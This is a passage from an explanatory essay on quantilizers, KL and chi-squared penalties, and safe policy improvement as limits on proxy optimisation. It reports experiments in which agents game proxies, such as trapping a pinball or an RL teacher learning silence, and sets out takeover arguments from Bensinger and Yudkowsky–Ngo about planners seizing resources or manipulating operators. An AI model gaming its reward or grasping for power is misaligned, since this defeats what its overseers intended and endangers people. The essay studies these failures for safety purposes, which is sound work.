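average reward − η × (largest ratio of its visits to the baseline's visits, over all states),

where η sets how much the designers worry about the penalty. Kosoy proved that a computer can find the best policy in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, so this is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimisation. It would catch the missed phone calls if each state recorded how long a patient had gone without one. Someone would still have to think of including that in the model.

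### When hidden effects can be good

The bound assumes that hidden effects can only be costs. Carey dropped this assumption and asked which strategy gives the best guaranteed result if the implicit reward (the hidden cost with its sign reversed) averages at least −k over the managers' plans.

If the implicit reward is never positive, quantilizing gives the best guarantee:

expected intended value ≥ expected proxy score − k/q.

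Suppose the managers' proposals score 100 names on average, with a standard deviation of 5, and their hidden harm averages at most half a name.

| q | Average proxy score | Hidden cost, at most | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 100 | 0.5 | 99.5 |
| 0.5 | 104 | 1 | 103 |
| 0.2 | 107 | 2.5 | 104.5 |
| 0.1 | 108.8 | 5 | 103.8 |
| 0.01 | 113.3 | 50 | 63.3 |

The guarantee is highest near q = 0.2. Lowering q further raises the score slowly, while the possible hidden loss doubles each time q halves. If the managers' hidden loss averaged 5 names instead of half a name, no value of q would guarantee much more than the 95 from imitating them.

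Small hidden benefits weaken the guarantee, because benefits from some plans can offset harm from others in the managers' average. If a plan can have a hidden benefit of up to one name, the guarantee at q = 0.2 falls from 104.5 to 100.5.

If hidden benefits have no limit but hidden harm cannot exceed c, then either maximising or imitating gives the best guarantee. Maximising guarantees the top score minus c, and imitating guarantees the managers' average score minus k. Carey divides any other strategy into a part that imitates and a remainder, and proves that its guarantee is at best a weighted average of these two guarantees, so a quantilizer is never the best choice here.

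If neither harm nor benefit has a limit, only imitation has any guarantee. Suppose 1% of the managers' plans do hidden harm worth 1,000 names, and another 1% do hidden good worth 1,000 names. These effects average to zero, so the managers' record looks harmless. But a quantilizer with q = 0.01 might choose only the harmful plans. MIRI's announcement of Taylor's paper mentions the related weakness that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

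In *When to use quantilization*, Carey argues that a limit on harm is unrealistic for powerful AI systems, since their actions could do astronomical damage. For a fully general, autonomous task, both harm and benefit may be unlimited. Carey leaves open whether there are important tasks where hidden effects are only harmful. For such a task, doing somewhat better than a human would have to be enough, and the instructions and demonstrations together would have to contain everything that matters. The hospital's request may come close, since a new rota is unlikely to have enormous unintended benefits.

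### Cut-offs that fail

Even when the bound holds, it may not be useful. In 2017, Stuart Armstrong described several ways the choice of cut-off can go wrong. If q is too large, the quantilizer chooses from so many mediocre plans that it achieves little. If q is too small, every plan it might choose does a lot of hidden harm, as in the hospital example at q = 0.01.

Sometimes no cut-off works, because the only way to get a high score is to do harm. Suppose the hospital's operating theatres are already full, so deleting patients is the only way to reach 105. If 1% of the managers' proposals involve deletions, a planner that draws proposals until one reaches 105 is certain to delete patients. This is consistent with the bound, which allows a 1% risk to grow by a factor of 100. Armstrong comments that in such a case we have chosen a terrible proxy.

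Armstrong suggested setting tasks for which a safe and effective plan certainly exists. To get a paperclip, people could give an AI some steel, the equipment to melt it and a pair of manipulator arms, and cap the score at one paperclip. If people can see how to make a paperclip with these things, there are probably many similar plans that are also safe. In the hospital example, people would check that some operating theatres are free on Saturdays before making the request.

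Another suggestion is to discard the highest scores as well. In the hospital, ignoring the top 2% of proposals and choosing from the next 10% would always return the Saturday clinic. But this only works because the harmful plans happen to score highest. If the designers know nothing about where the harm lies, discarding the top plans lowers the score without improving the worst case. Discarding them can be right if the designers know more, for instance that the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, which makes a score of 500 more suspicious than a score of 109. It might then be best to always pick a plan at one particular percentile, although small mistakes about the errors can greatly change which percentile is right.

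### How much can a quantilizer do?

The writer itaibn0 argued in 2021 that a quantilizer is practically the same as a maximiser with a limit on the length of its output. Suppose the base distribution consists of random bit strings that encode strategies. A strategy that takes n bits to describe makes up roughly one in 2ⁿ of them, so a quantilizer with q a little below 1/2ⁿ must do at least as well as the best n-bit strategy. Conversely, a maximiser could choose from a fixed list of random strategies. One of the first 2ⁿ or so will probably be in the top 1/2ⁿ, and identifying it takes only about n bits. A quantilizer is therefore about as powerful as a maximiser that can output log₂(1/q) bits. AI safety researchers had already considered controlling an AI by restricting its output and generally found this unsatisfactory, so itaibn0 considered quantilizers a failure.

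A commenter replied that everything depends on the base distribution. If a robot draws from random motor commands, nearly all of them leave it twitching on the floor, so it needs an extremely small q to make coffee. But if people steer the robot with a joystick and make coffee half the time, a quantilizer that draws from the top quarter of their attempts will do better than they do. By itaibn0's formula, this quantilizer is equivalent to a maximiser that can output only two bits, which select among attempts a person might have made.

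This seems right, and it is reassuring about weak requests. The hospital's request needs about 2.3 bits of selection, far too few to describe a scheme the managers would not have thought of. However, the equivalence covers only outputs. The same commenter noted that an AI fitting one description might work differently inside from an AI fitting the other, and so might be more or less likely to exploit a flaw in its own hardware.

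Adam Jermyn argues in *Quantilizers and Generative Models* (2022) that a quantilizer may not be worth building if it adds so little to its base. The natural way to get a base distribution is to train a language model on human text and ask it how a good person would carry out the task. Drawing one answer gives roughly the ability of a random good person, who is unlikely to take over the world but also unlikely to solve problems in quantum chemistry. Drawing many answers and keeping the best gives better results, but the model assigns lower probability to these answers, so they are further from what good people do. The best answer might come from the model playing a biologist on the best day of their life, or from it playing a deceptive AI that pretends to be a biologist.

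Jermyn also points out that getting log₂(1/q) bits of improvement takes about 1/q samples, so ten bits take about 1,000. That computing power would probably be better used to train a larger model for longer. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) similarly concludes that quantilizers and satisficers are unlikely to be cost-effective, because they restrict everything the agent plans and does.

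One commenter replied to Jermyn that quantilizers are meant to be safer than systems that don't imitate anyone, when the training data is safe and the task needs little filtering. The commenter said they are not meant to make generative models safer, and suggested training a second model on the filtered answers to reduce the computation needed.

Another commenter proposed repeating this process, so that the model learns from its own best answers and its standard of work gradually improves. Jermyn did not find this very comforting, since there might be a continuous path from an average human to a dangerous model. The bound supports this concern because the factors multiply across rounds, so three rounds at q = 0.1 can raise the risk as much as a single choice at q = 0.001.

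These objections are strongest for people who want superhuman results. Someone who makes a weak request has already accepted less, and the hospital's planner needs only about five draws from the baseline.

### Is the baseline safe?

The strength of the bound depends on the baseline. *Embedded Agency* (2019) asks where a trusted distribution would come from and how anyone would estimate its expected error. It also warns that people would be tempted to keep raising the acceptable level of risk, because each increase seems to improve performance until the system fails, possibly without warning.

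People sometimes game the measure themselves. In the comments on *When to use quantilization*, Carey discussed a school that picks a teacher at random from those whose pupils' test scores exceed some threshold. This works if "counterfeit performance" among the teachers is limited, but Carey noted that they might all exploit the tests as far as they can. In a real case, the clerks in Phoenix changed dates in the appointment records. A planner that drew on their usual practice would have treated falsified dates as normal.

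*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) calculates exactly how this can go wrong in a case with only five possible outputs. The base distribution has an average true reward of about 0.31. When the proxy overrates a poor output that the base is already likely to produce, selecting for the proxy lowers the true reward from the start. A method that could change the base distribution only slightly did no better, reaching 0.87 on the proxy but only about 0.04 on true reward.

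A baseline can also be less safe than its record suggests. Suppose the hospital has ten years of monthly plans without a disaster. That record is still compatible with a risk of about 2.5% a month, and choosing only from the fifth of proposals that meet a request could raise the risk to about 12%. One of Jermyn's commenters thought the guarantee disappears if an action's hidden harm has no upper limit. Strictly, the theorem needs only the baseline's average harm to be limited, but when a rare plan could be arbitrarily bad, we can't establish from an ordinary record that the average is small.

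A very accurate model of the managers might predict with near certainty which plan they would propose, leaving no distribution to choose from. One suggestion is to vary the circumstances slightly, for example by listing the options in a different order, and ask what the managers would have proposed each time. This assumes that people often miss a good plan because they didn't think of it, not because they rejected it.

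The base distribution also determines whether a quantilizer hands its work to a maximiser, as Armstrong feared a satisficer would. According to MIRI, a quantilizer can avoid this if such delegation would be bizarre under its base distribution. But *Embedded Agency* notes that a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve its own method of choosing when it improves itself or builds new agents. It is protected only by how rarely people would delegate in this way, so the protection disappears if the managers routinely hand difficult scheduling problems to powerful AI systems.

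*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) offers a method for when there are several possible baselines and nobody knows which to trust. The method draws an answer from a randomly chosen model, and is more likely to reject the answer if too few of the other models would have given it. After a set number of rejections, it gives no answer. The risk then depends on the safest few models instead of the one that happened to produce the answer. The designers have to decide how many models they believe are safe and how many attempts to allow. Allowing fewer attempts makes the output safer, but the method then gives no answer more often.

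### Tests

Carey tested quantilizers in 2019 on three simulated tasks, each with a proxy that differs from the real goal. In Mountain Car, a car between two hills should reach a finish line quickly, but the proxy rewards it for being far to the right. In Hopper, a one-legged robot should travel forward without falling, but the proxy rewards leaning forward. In Video Pinball, the proxy is the game score, and the true reward is that score minus a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers, where it collects points indefinitely.

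Human players provided 901 demonstrations for the car, 3,835 for the robot and 380 for pinball. For each quantilizer, Carey ranked the demonstrations by proxy score and trained a neural network to imitate only the top fraction. Carey compared the quantilizers with a network that imitated all the demonstrations and a reinforcement learning agent that maximised the proxy.

All three maximisers exploited the proxy. The car stayed on the right-hand hill, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball agent trapped the ball. The quantilizers achieved a higher true reward than the maximisers in every task, although the theory did not guarantee this in any of them.

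The comparison with plain imitation was less favourable. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 did much better than imitation, but larger values of q hardly improved on it. In the other two tasks, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The pinball result is surprising because pinball was the only task where the hidden effects were purely harmful, so the theory gave quantilizers a guarantee there. Carey points out that the theorems are about exact quantilizers, whereas these networks only approximated one from limited demonstrations. The top 1% is about 38 of the robot's demonstrations but only about 4 of the pinball games.

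*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) tested the related method of taking the best of N samples. The experiment used 12,600 responses from a small language model to each of 1,000 prompts. One reward model served as the true reward and supplied the preference labels used to train the proxies. Where selecting by the proxy caused problems, true reward rose with N up to a threshold and then fell. Picking the best of a few responses therefore improved on the base model, but the threshold depends on how far the proxy departs from the true reward, which can't be determined from the proxy's scores alone.

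## Does staying close to a learned model of the baseline work?

Nobody could ask hospital managers for thousands of proposals, so a real planner would draw on a trained model of what they would propose. Language model developers already do something similar. They train a base model to predict human text, then train it further to score highly on a reward model, with a penalty for departing from the base model. According to *ARMOR* (2026), such penalties remain widely used, although the trained model can still collapse onto a few high-scoring patterns.

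The usual penalty is the KL divergence. If Q is the base distribution and P is the new one, then

KL(P‖Q) = sum over all plans p of P(p) × ln(P(p)/Q(p)).

The logarithm measures how many times more likely a plan has become, and the sum weights it by how often the new policy chooses that plan. The total is zero if nothing has changed and infinite if the new policy ever chooses a plan the base model never would.

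An optimiser can choose a plan that the base model considers very unlikely, but not impossible, with little KL divergence from that model. Making a one-in-a-million plan certain produces a divergence of only ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8 nats. If the plan takes 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) to write, that averages 0.014 nats per token. Raising the plan's probability from one in a million to 1% produces a divergence of about 0.08 nats, even though the plan is now 10,000 times as likely.

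A quantilizer with q = 0.1 has a KL divergence of ln(10), about 2.3 nats, from its base distribution, and it makes no plan more than 10 times as likely as it is under that distribution. Another policy with the same divergence could choose a plan with a one-in-a-million base probability about 20% of the time. Limiting the total divergence therefore gives much weaker protection against rare disasters than limiting how much more likely each plan can become.

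*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) uses a standard inequality to show how much protection remains. The probability of any given kind of harm can rise or fall by at most √(KL/2). This limit is 10 percentage points at a KL divergence of 0.02 nats, but it reaches 100 points at 2 nats, where the inequality no longer guarantees any protection.

### Setting the penalty

Suppose the planner maximises its expected score minus β times the KL divergence, where β sets the weight of the penalty. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) gives the best policy exactly. It chooses each plan with probability proportional to

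Q(p) × exp(U(p)/β).

*GARDO* (2025) points out that if two plans are equally likely under the base model, the proxy alone determines which is chosen. A less likely plan can also be chosen if its proxy score is high enough.

The table applies the formula to the three hospital plans. It assumes that the model copies the managers perfectly and that all their other proposals score 100.

| How the planner chooses | Saturday clinic | Delete patients | Change the software | Other proposals |
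|---|---|---|---|---|
| As the managers would | 20% | 1% | 0.01% | 79% |
| β = 200 | 20% | 4% | 0.07% | 76% |
| β = 50 | 5% | 74% | 6% | 15% |
| β = 20 | 0% | 37% | 63% | 0% |
| β = 1, each outcome capped at 105 | 89% | 7% | 0.07% | 4% |

Without the cap, no value of β makes the clinic noticeably more common than it was with the managers. Capping the score leaves the deletions with almost no advantage over the clinic, so the penalty works much better with the weak request than alone.

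A designer with a modest target could look for the strongest penalty that still lets the model reach it. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows how to forecast the gain for each penalty from samples of the base model, before any further training, but the forecast covers only the gain on the proxy.

Some developers replace the base model with the newly trained one partway through training. According to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), k rounds of this should have the same optimal policy as a single round with the penalty divided by k. In the hospital example, four rounds at β = 200 would therefore have the same optimal policy as one at β = 50, where the planner deletes patients 74% of the time. In the paper's experiments, however, true reward was significantly higher with these resets than in a single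 round. The paper attributes this to how training proceeds, which the formula for the optimal policy does not include.

### When the model is unsure what people would do

So far we have assumed that the base model copies the managers perfectly. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when the base model only predicts what trusted people would do, and can be wrong.

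Suppose the managers never delete patients, but the model gives deletions a 1% chance. The managers' divergence from the model is only 0.01 nats, which is excellent by the usual standard for training a predictor. A planner that copies the model exactly has no divergence from it, but its divergence from the managers is infinite because it sometimes deletes patients, which they never do. Training penalises a model heavily for ruling out things that people do, but only lightly for allowing things that they don't.

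A careful predictor also has good reason to allow such things in a new situation. Cohen and colleagues prove this for an idealised predictor that covers every hypothesis a computer program can express and gives shorter programs more weight. For any hypothesis about how the managers behave, there is a rival hypothesis that they behave exactly that way until some event first happens, and then start maximising the planner's score. No amount of data from before the event can separate the two hypotheses, because both fit it equally well.

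The rival's program is slightly longer because it must also describe the event, the score and a way of searching for high-scoring actions. If that takes n extra bits, the rival keeps at least 1/2ⁿ of the original hypothesis's weight. An agent can then wait for the event and switch to maximising, which uses about 0.69n nats of its allowance in total, however long it goes on maximising. If n were 1,000, the switch would use about 700 nats, which an agent allowed an average of 0.01 nats per token could accumulate over 70,000 tokens.

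More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened before, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly. To illustrate, they compare the simplest new thing that happened to you last month with the simplest new thing in your second month of life. Developers of self-driving cars have the same difficulty, since unprecedented road conditions keep occurring even with enormous datasets.

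To see whether anything similar happens in practice, the researchers trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral, a language model, played the student and also served as the agent's base model. Another program scored how positive the student's replies were, and the agent received that score as its reward. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens, with a fixed total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats.

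With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and an empty reply counts as neutral, which earns half the maximum reward. The agent also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more replies. Most of the divergence from the base model came in the first few turns, because once both sides had been silent for a while, the base model gave further silence a high probability. With 10 nats, the agent shifted towards the same behaviour but was less successful. In transcript comparisons, GPT-3.5 rated the base model's teaching above the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time and above the 10-nat agent's 85% of the time.

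A budget of 10 nats is enough for an agent to always do something that the base model would do in one conversation out of 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence. If they are right, the agent stayed within 10 nats of the model but moved further than that from the people it imitates. With the same total budget, silence was about as frequent in longer conversations as in shorter ones at 10 nats, and more frequent at 20. They therefore advise developers to watch the total divergence instead of the average per token.

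The experiment supports part of the theory. It shows an agent using a small budget to switch to a simple behaviour that people would rarely choose, but Cohen and colleagues acknowledge it does not show that nearly optimal behaviour is simple. The agents also maximised their reward within the budget. An agent with a modest target could have stopped long before it reached silence.

Their remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about the trusted people and assigns each action the lowest probability that any hypothesis assigns it. Suppose three hypotheses assign the Saturday clinic probabilities of 20%, 25% and 15%, and assign deletions probabilities of 1%, 0.1% and 0%. The imitator assigns the clinic 15% and deletions 0%. Its probabilities add up to less than 100%, and it asks people for help the rest of the time.

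If one of the hypotheses is correct, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the people themselves would, so any policy within a KL budget of the imitator is also within that budget of the people. The probability that the imitator asks for help falls towards zero over time. But nobody knows how to compute this imitator efficiently, and Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to substitute a handful of trained models where mistakes could be catastrophic. The method would also limit superhuman performance, though this matters less for someone who asks for only slightly better results than people already achieve.

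### A small chance of an enormous error

Even a perfect model of the managers would not make a small KL divergence safe if the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues prove that a policy can then have an arbitrarily high average proxy score with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

Suppose the managers want an average of five more names a month, with as little departure from their usual practice as possible. As before, the plans' real effects follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5, and the chance of an error above x names is 1/x². Raising the average real effect by five names requires a departure of half a nat. But the planner could raise the average score by the same amount by behaving normally 399 times in 400 and otherwise picking a plan whose error exceeds 1,000 names, since such errors average 2,000 names. This departs from usual practice by only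 0.017 nats and treats no extra patients. If the planner relied on errors above a million names instead, the departure would be about 0.00003 nats.

A plan can't remove more names than a real waiting list holds, which rules out the larger errors, but many lists are long enough to allow the smaller ones. When the request is for a slightly better average, minimising KL divergence therefore favours rare, extreme errors over ordinary improvements.

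Kwa and colleagues make a similar point about capping the average score. Once the average reaches the cap, the planner gains nothing by raising it further, so it reduces its KL divergence instead, which also reduces any real improvement. Capping each outcome's score prevents this but can introduce other errors. For example, a stock-trading agent whose profits and losses are capped has no incentive to account for enormous losses.

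If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, weakening the penalty can raise true value without limit, just as a higher threshold can.

Kwa and colleagues tested which case applies to language models by searching for text that would get extreme scores from Starling 7B-alpha, one of the two reward models they examined. The highest-scoring text they found was so improbable under the baseline that using it 1% of the time would add over 13 nats of KL divergence, while raising the average score by only about 0.02. This is good evidence that an optimiser could not use that text to raise its average score much while staying close to the baseline. They did not search all possible text, so they cannot rule out more extreme scores elsewhere.

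Light tails alone don't guarantee a good result. In one example from Kwa and colleagues, the proxy's errors average zero at every level of true value, but only mediocre plans have any error. The highest scores then come from mediocre plans with large errors, so extreme selection does no good. Kwa and colleagues suspect that a link like this between error and value explains why true performance falls when developers optimise small reward models too hard. They conclude that the KL penalty cannot by itself explain why current training methods work as well as they do.

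### A stricter measure of closeness

The chi-squared divergence, which penalises sharp rises in probability more heavily, is

χ²(P‖Q) = sum over all plans p of Q(p) × (P(p)/Q(p) − 1)².

Making a one-in-a-million plan certain gives a chi-squared divergence of 999,999, compared with a KL divergence of 13.8. Relying on larger errors also no longer reduces the divergence. The chi-squared divergence is about 6 whether the errors relied on are above a thousand names or above a million, compared with about 1.7 for the real improvement.

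This is the divergence in the earlier guarantee from Laidlaw and colleagues, which takes only a few steps to derive. Let u and v be the proxy and the true value, each measured in standard deviations from its average under the baseline. Both then have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 under the baseline, and the average of their product is the correlation, r. The quantity u − rv also averages zero, and its variance is

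1 − 2r² + r² = 1 − r².

Under the new policy, the average of u − rv is g − r × (true gain), where g is the gain on the proxy. This average was zero before, so it comes entirely from the changes in probability. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits the sum of products of two sets of numbers, gives

g − r × (true gain) ≤ √((1 − r²) × χ²).

Solving this for the true gain gives the guarantee.

Suppose the proxy follows a normal distribution and a quantilizer picks from the top 10% of plans. The proxy gain is 1.755 and χ² is 1/0.1 − 1 = 9. At a correlation of 0.6, the guarantee is

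(1/0.6) × (1.755 − 0.8 × 3) ≈ −1.08,

so the policy could be more than a standard deviation worse than the baseline. At a correlation of 0.9, it is at least 0.50 better. The table gives the results for stronger and weaker selection.

| Plans that qualify | Proxy gain | χ² | Guarantee at r = 0.6 | Guarantee at r = 0.9 | Correlation needed for a positive guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 50% | 0.80 | 1 | About 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
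| Top 20% | 1.40 | 4 | −0.33 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Top 10% | 1.755 | 9 | −1.08 | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| Top 1% | 2.67 | 99 | −8.82 | −1.86 | 0.96 |

A weaker request can therefore be met safely with a worse proxy. These are worst cases, and the typical result may be much better. If the proxy and the true value follow a joint normal distribution, the top 10% by proxy score average about 1.05 standard deviations above the mean in true value, even at a correlation of 0.6.

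Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, sharpen the guarantee to

true gain ≥ r × g − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − g²).

For the top 10%, this raises the worst case from −1.08 to −0.89 at a correlation of 0.6, and from 0.50 to 0.52 at 0.9. The correlation needed to break even is the same.

Their formula also suggests a gentler way to answer a weak request. The second term disappears when χ² equals g², which happens if the planner raises or lowers each plan's probability by a fraction proportional to how far its score is above or below average. For a gain of half a standard deviation, a plan that scores one standard deviation above average becomes 1.5 times as likely, and one that scores one below becomes half as likely. The guaranteed true gain is r × 0.5, or 0.3 at a correlation of 0.6. Choosing only from the top half guarantees nothing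 at that correlation. For this gain, the method works only if no plan scores more than two standard deviations below average, because probabilities can't be negative.

The guarantee also requires a planner that can adjust every probability freely, but an agent usually controls its actions and not the circumstances it starts in. Laidlaw and colleagues construct cases where some policy improves on the baseline in both proxy and true value, but no available policy has a positive guarantee.

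The experiments tested several penalties in five settings. One setting involves a chatbot, and another involves a robot that waters tomatoes and can stand under a sprinkler, where every plant looks watered to it. The table gives the median true reward from five training runs, and higher numbers are better.

| Setting | Baseline | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on situations and actions | Trained on true reward |
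|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | Not tested |

Either penalty prevented most of the damage. In the pandemic and insulin settings, the KL penalty on actions improved little or not at all on the baseline, and the chi-squared penalty did better. For the chatbot, penalising actions is the same as penalising situations and actions together, and the difference between KL and chi-squared was small.

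These results somewhat overstate how well the method would work in practice, because each uses the penalty weight that gave the highest true reward. Liu and colleagues point out that designers can't choose the weight this way without knowing the true reward. They also found that policies trained with the chi-squared penalty still reached some situations that the baseline never did, where the guarantee does not apply. The program that estimates the divergence had received too little training, and training it for longer greatly reduced the problem.

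Their own method trains the policy against the worst true reward consistent with an assumed correlation. In their tests, it had better worst-case results than the earlier method and competitive average true reward. Someone still has to choose the correlation, and they say there is no principled way to do so.

### Departing only where there are data

Safe policy improvement instead allows a new policy to depart from the baseline only where there is enough evidence that the change is an improvement. In 2015, Philip Thomas and colleagues proposed testing a new policy on data collected under the old one, and adopting the new policy only if a statistical lower limit on its performance was high enough.

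In *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2017), Romain Laroche and colleagues apply the idea to individual decisions. Their method counts how often each action appears in the data for each situation. If the count is below a threshold, the new policy copies the baseline's probability for that action. It gives the remaining probability to the action with the highest estimated reward among those that meet the threshold. They prove that, with high probability, the new policy is at most slightly worse than the baseline.

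A variant can lower the probability of a rarely tried action that looks bad, but can never raise it. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) notes that this variant does better in experiments, although the safety proof covers only the original method. The paper's own softer method improved both safety and average performance in its tests.

Such a method's improvements are safe only as judged by the measured reward. In the hospital, it would leave the software change at 0.01% if the managers had tried that change only twice. But if they had deleted patients from the list in 50 past months, the data would show beyond reasonable doubt that deletions shorten it, so the method would confidently recommend them.

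Collecting more of the same data would not help. Moya and colleagues prove this for language models that learn from automatic checks, such as tests of whether code runs correctly. A check may accept a wrong answer, and the training record then looks the same as if the answer had been right. Two worlds could therefore have identical records even if the right and wrong answers among those accepted were swapped. Any adjustment that makes wrong answers rarer in one world makes right answers rarer in the other. So no method that uses only this record can guarantee fewer wrong answers without losing right ones. The proof also covers KL penalties.

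Moya and colleagues get around this by auditing some of the accepted answers to check whether they are correct. Their method uses the audits to push the model away from accepted errors without slowing the growth in its measured reward. In a language model whose correctness was falling as its reward rose, the method reversed the fall. The proof assumes that audits cover every kind of error the model makes, but the method also worked in experiments with partial audits. For the hospital, an audit might mean phoning some of the patients who are no longer on the list.

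Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, show how to use a record of harm to decide how far a new policy may depart from a safe one. They cap each action's probability at a multiple of its probability under the safe policy, then rescale the probabilities to add up to 100%. This resembles the cap in a quantilizer, but the data determine the multiple. The method starts with a very small multiple and raises it in steps, each time reweighting the safe policy's past cases to estimate how much harm the resulting policy would do. It stops before the estimate exceeds the limit users set.

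Choosing the boldest policy that looks safe would favour policies whose risk the data understate. To guard against this, the method adds an imaginary case with the worst possible outcome and requires every smaller multiple to pass as well. The expected harm is then at most the users' limit plus an error term, which depends on how much a single past case can change the chosen multiple.

In a simulated design task based on biological sequences, more than 80% of an uncontrolled policy's proposals soon broke the rules. The method kept the violation rate near the chosen limit. Loose limits, which allowed more than 60% of proposals to break the rules, led to slightly better designs than no limit, probably because the policy wasted fewer attempts.

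The guarantee covers only recorded harm, averaged across cases like those in the record, so it may not hold if circumstances change. It also needs a lot of data when the acceptable risk is small. Because the method counts the imaginary case as a failure, enforcing a limit of one disaster in 10,000 takes at least 9,999 past cases. A hospital that adopts one plan a month would need more than 800 years to collect them.

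## Is the danger in the task rather than in the planner?

Staying close to a baseline helps only if the baseline's plans include a safe one that does the job. Some AI safety researchers doubt that such a plan is easy to find for very hard tasks. They think nearly every plan that would work is dangerous, no matter who or what came up with it. If they are right, a weak request may be safe only for easy tasks.

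### A random plan that works

Rob Bensinger makes this argument in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023). He imagines drawing a plan at random from all the plans that anyone could write down, with shorter plans more likely to come up. All we know about the plan is that carrying it out would achieve something far beyond present human ability. His example is fast whole-brain emulation, which means running a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer at high speed. Bensinger expects that carrying out this plan would very probably kill everyone, for these reasons:

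1. The goal is so hard that reaching it usually takes knowledge and technology that could also do great harm.
2. A plan is more likely to succeed if it also gathers as many resources as possible and removes possible threats.
3. People's bodies, and the food, water and air they need, are resources. People are also a possible threat, because they could build a rival AI that carries out a different plan.
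4. So the vast majority of the plans that succeed would kill everyone, though a few would not.

None of this requires an AI that hates people, which is why Bensinger places the danger in the task itself.

A calculation of odds shows what the argument needs. Call a plan "grasping" if it seizes resources and removes threats on a huge scale, and "modest" if it doesn't. Among the plans that succeed, the odds of grasping to modest are

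(share of grasping plans / share of modest plans) × (success rate of grasping plans / success rate of modest plans).

Suppose one plan in 1,000 is grasping and the rest are modest. If the task is easy and both kinds succeed equally often, one successful plan in 1,000 is grasping. If the task is very hard, grasping plans might succeed once in a million times and modest ones once in 10¹⁵. Grasping plans are then a billion times more likely to succeed, so a successful plan is about a million times more likely to be grasping than modest.

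Nobody knows the real numbers. Bensinger gives good reasons to expect the second ratio to grow as the task gets harder, but drawing shorter plans more often tends to lower it. Steps that gather resources make a plan longer and therefore rarer. If each extra bit of length halves a plan's chance of being drawn, 30 extra bits make it about a billion times rarer. If resource-gathering plans were that much rarer, the odds in the example would be about even.

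The hospital's request for 105 names is relatively easy to meet. A Saturday clinic can treat a few more patients without anyone seizing anything, so grasping plans have little advantage. The 1/s measure also rises with difficulty, since a goal that the managers would almost never reach has a tiny s.

### Yudkowsky and Ngo

Eliezer Yudkowsky had made a similar case in September 2021, in online conversations with the AI researcher Richard Ngo. Yudkowsky was looking for a "pivotal act", something a few people could do with the first very powerful AI to stop anyone else from destroying the world with one. His usual example was to build tiny self-copying machines that melt the world's graphics processors, the chips that AI runs on. He used it to show how much power such an act would need, and didn't intend anyone to do it.

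Ngo hoped that AI could become far better than people at science before it became good at taking over the world. Evolution shaped people to survive and compete, whereas engineers can train an AI to answer questions. An AI trained this way might write a plan without wanting to carry it out.

Yudkowsky replied that this would make little difference, because the plan would still come from a search for whatever leads to a certain outcome. As an example without a mind, he imagined a faulty time machine that outputs whatever actions will lead to more paperclips. Like Christiano's box Opt, it has no motives. But if killing its programmers would lead to more paperclips, it would output actions that kill them. Yudkowsky concluded that the danger comes from the search being strong and effective, rather than from how it works.

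Ngo proposed several safer designs, including a planner that works only on imaginary situations. Yudkowsky thought this might be somewhat safer, but that anyone could undo the protection by describing the real world to it. Ngo then asked about a planner that spends 99% of its time on the task and 1% on manipulating the people who will carry out the plan. Yudkowsky answered that a system designing microscopic machines is lethal if it spends 1% of its time thinking about how to kill its operators.

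Ngo also suggested that the planner could give only a short outline. Yudkowsky responded with a one-line program that prints "Hey Richard, go save the world!" This plan is short and safe, but it leaves all the hard thinking to Ngo. Yudkowsky thinks the danger comes from how hard the planner has to work to come up with the plan.

This is encouraging for weak requests if the planner draws on the managers' proposals, but less so if it compares a billion plans.

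Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, thought that leaving people to carry out the plan would help up to a point. A plan that kills everyone would work only if the people following it didn't realise what it would do, so it would need to be complicated enough to hide this. In the hospital, managers would notice an instruction to delete patients, but they might not notice that a new rota leaves nobody to phone patients who miss appointments.

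Yudkowsky and Ngo also disagreed about whether an AI could be good at science alone. Yudkowsky compared this to building a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones. Such a system is possible in principle, but the first one that learns to drive red cars will probably be able to drive blue ones too. Similarly, evolution selected people for chipping stone tools and outwitting each other, and the resulting abilities also let them build nuclear power plants.

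Ngo thought people were a special case because human genes can pass on very little knowledge. Each child has to learn about the world from scratch, which favours general learners, whereas AI training has no such bottleneck. Yudkowsky accepted this as a valid reason why people generalise so widely, but still expected AI trained on hard enough problems to do the same.

Neither Ngo nor Yudkowsky had experiments that could settle this. Ngo later objected that Yudkowsky's idea of a dangerous search was too loosely defined to make reliable predictions. They agreed that AI already beat people at quite a few tasks without being able to take over the world. But without a measure of how hard a task is, we can't tell from their exchange at what level of difficulty the danger begins.

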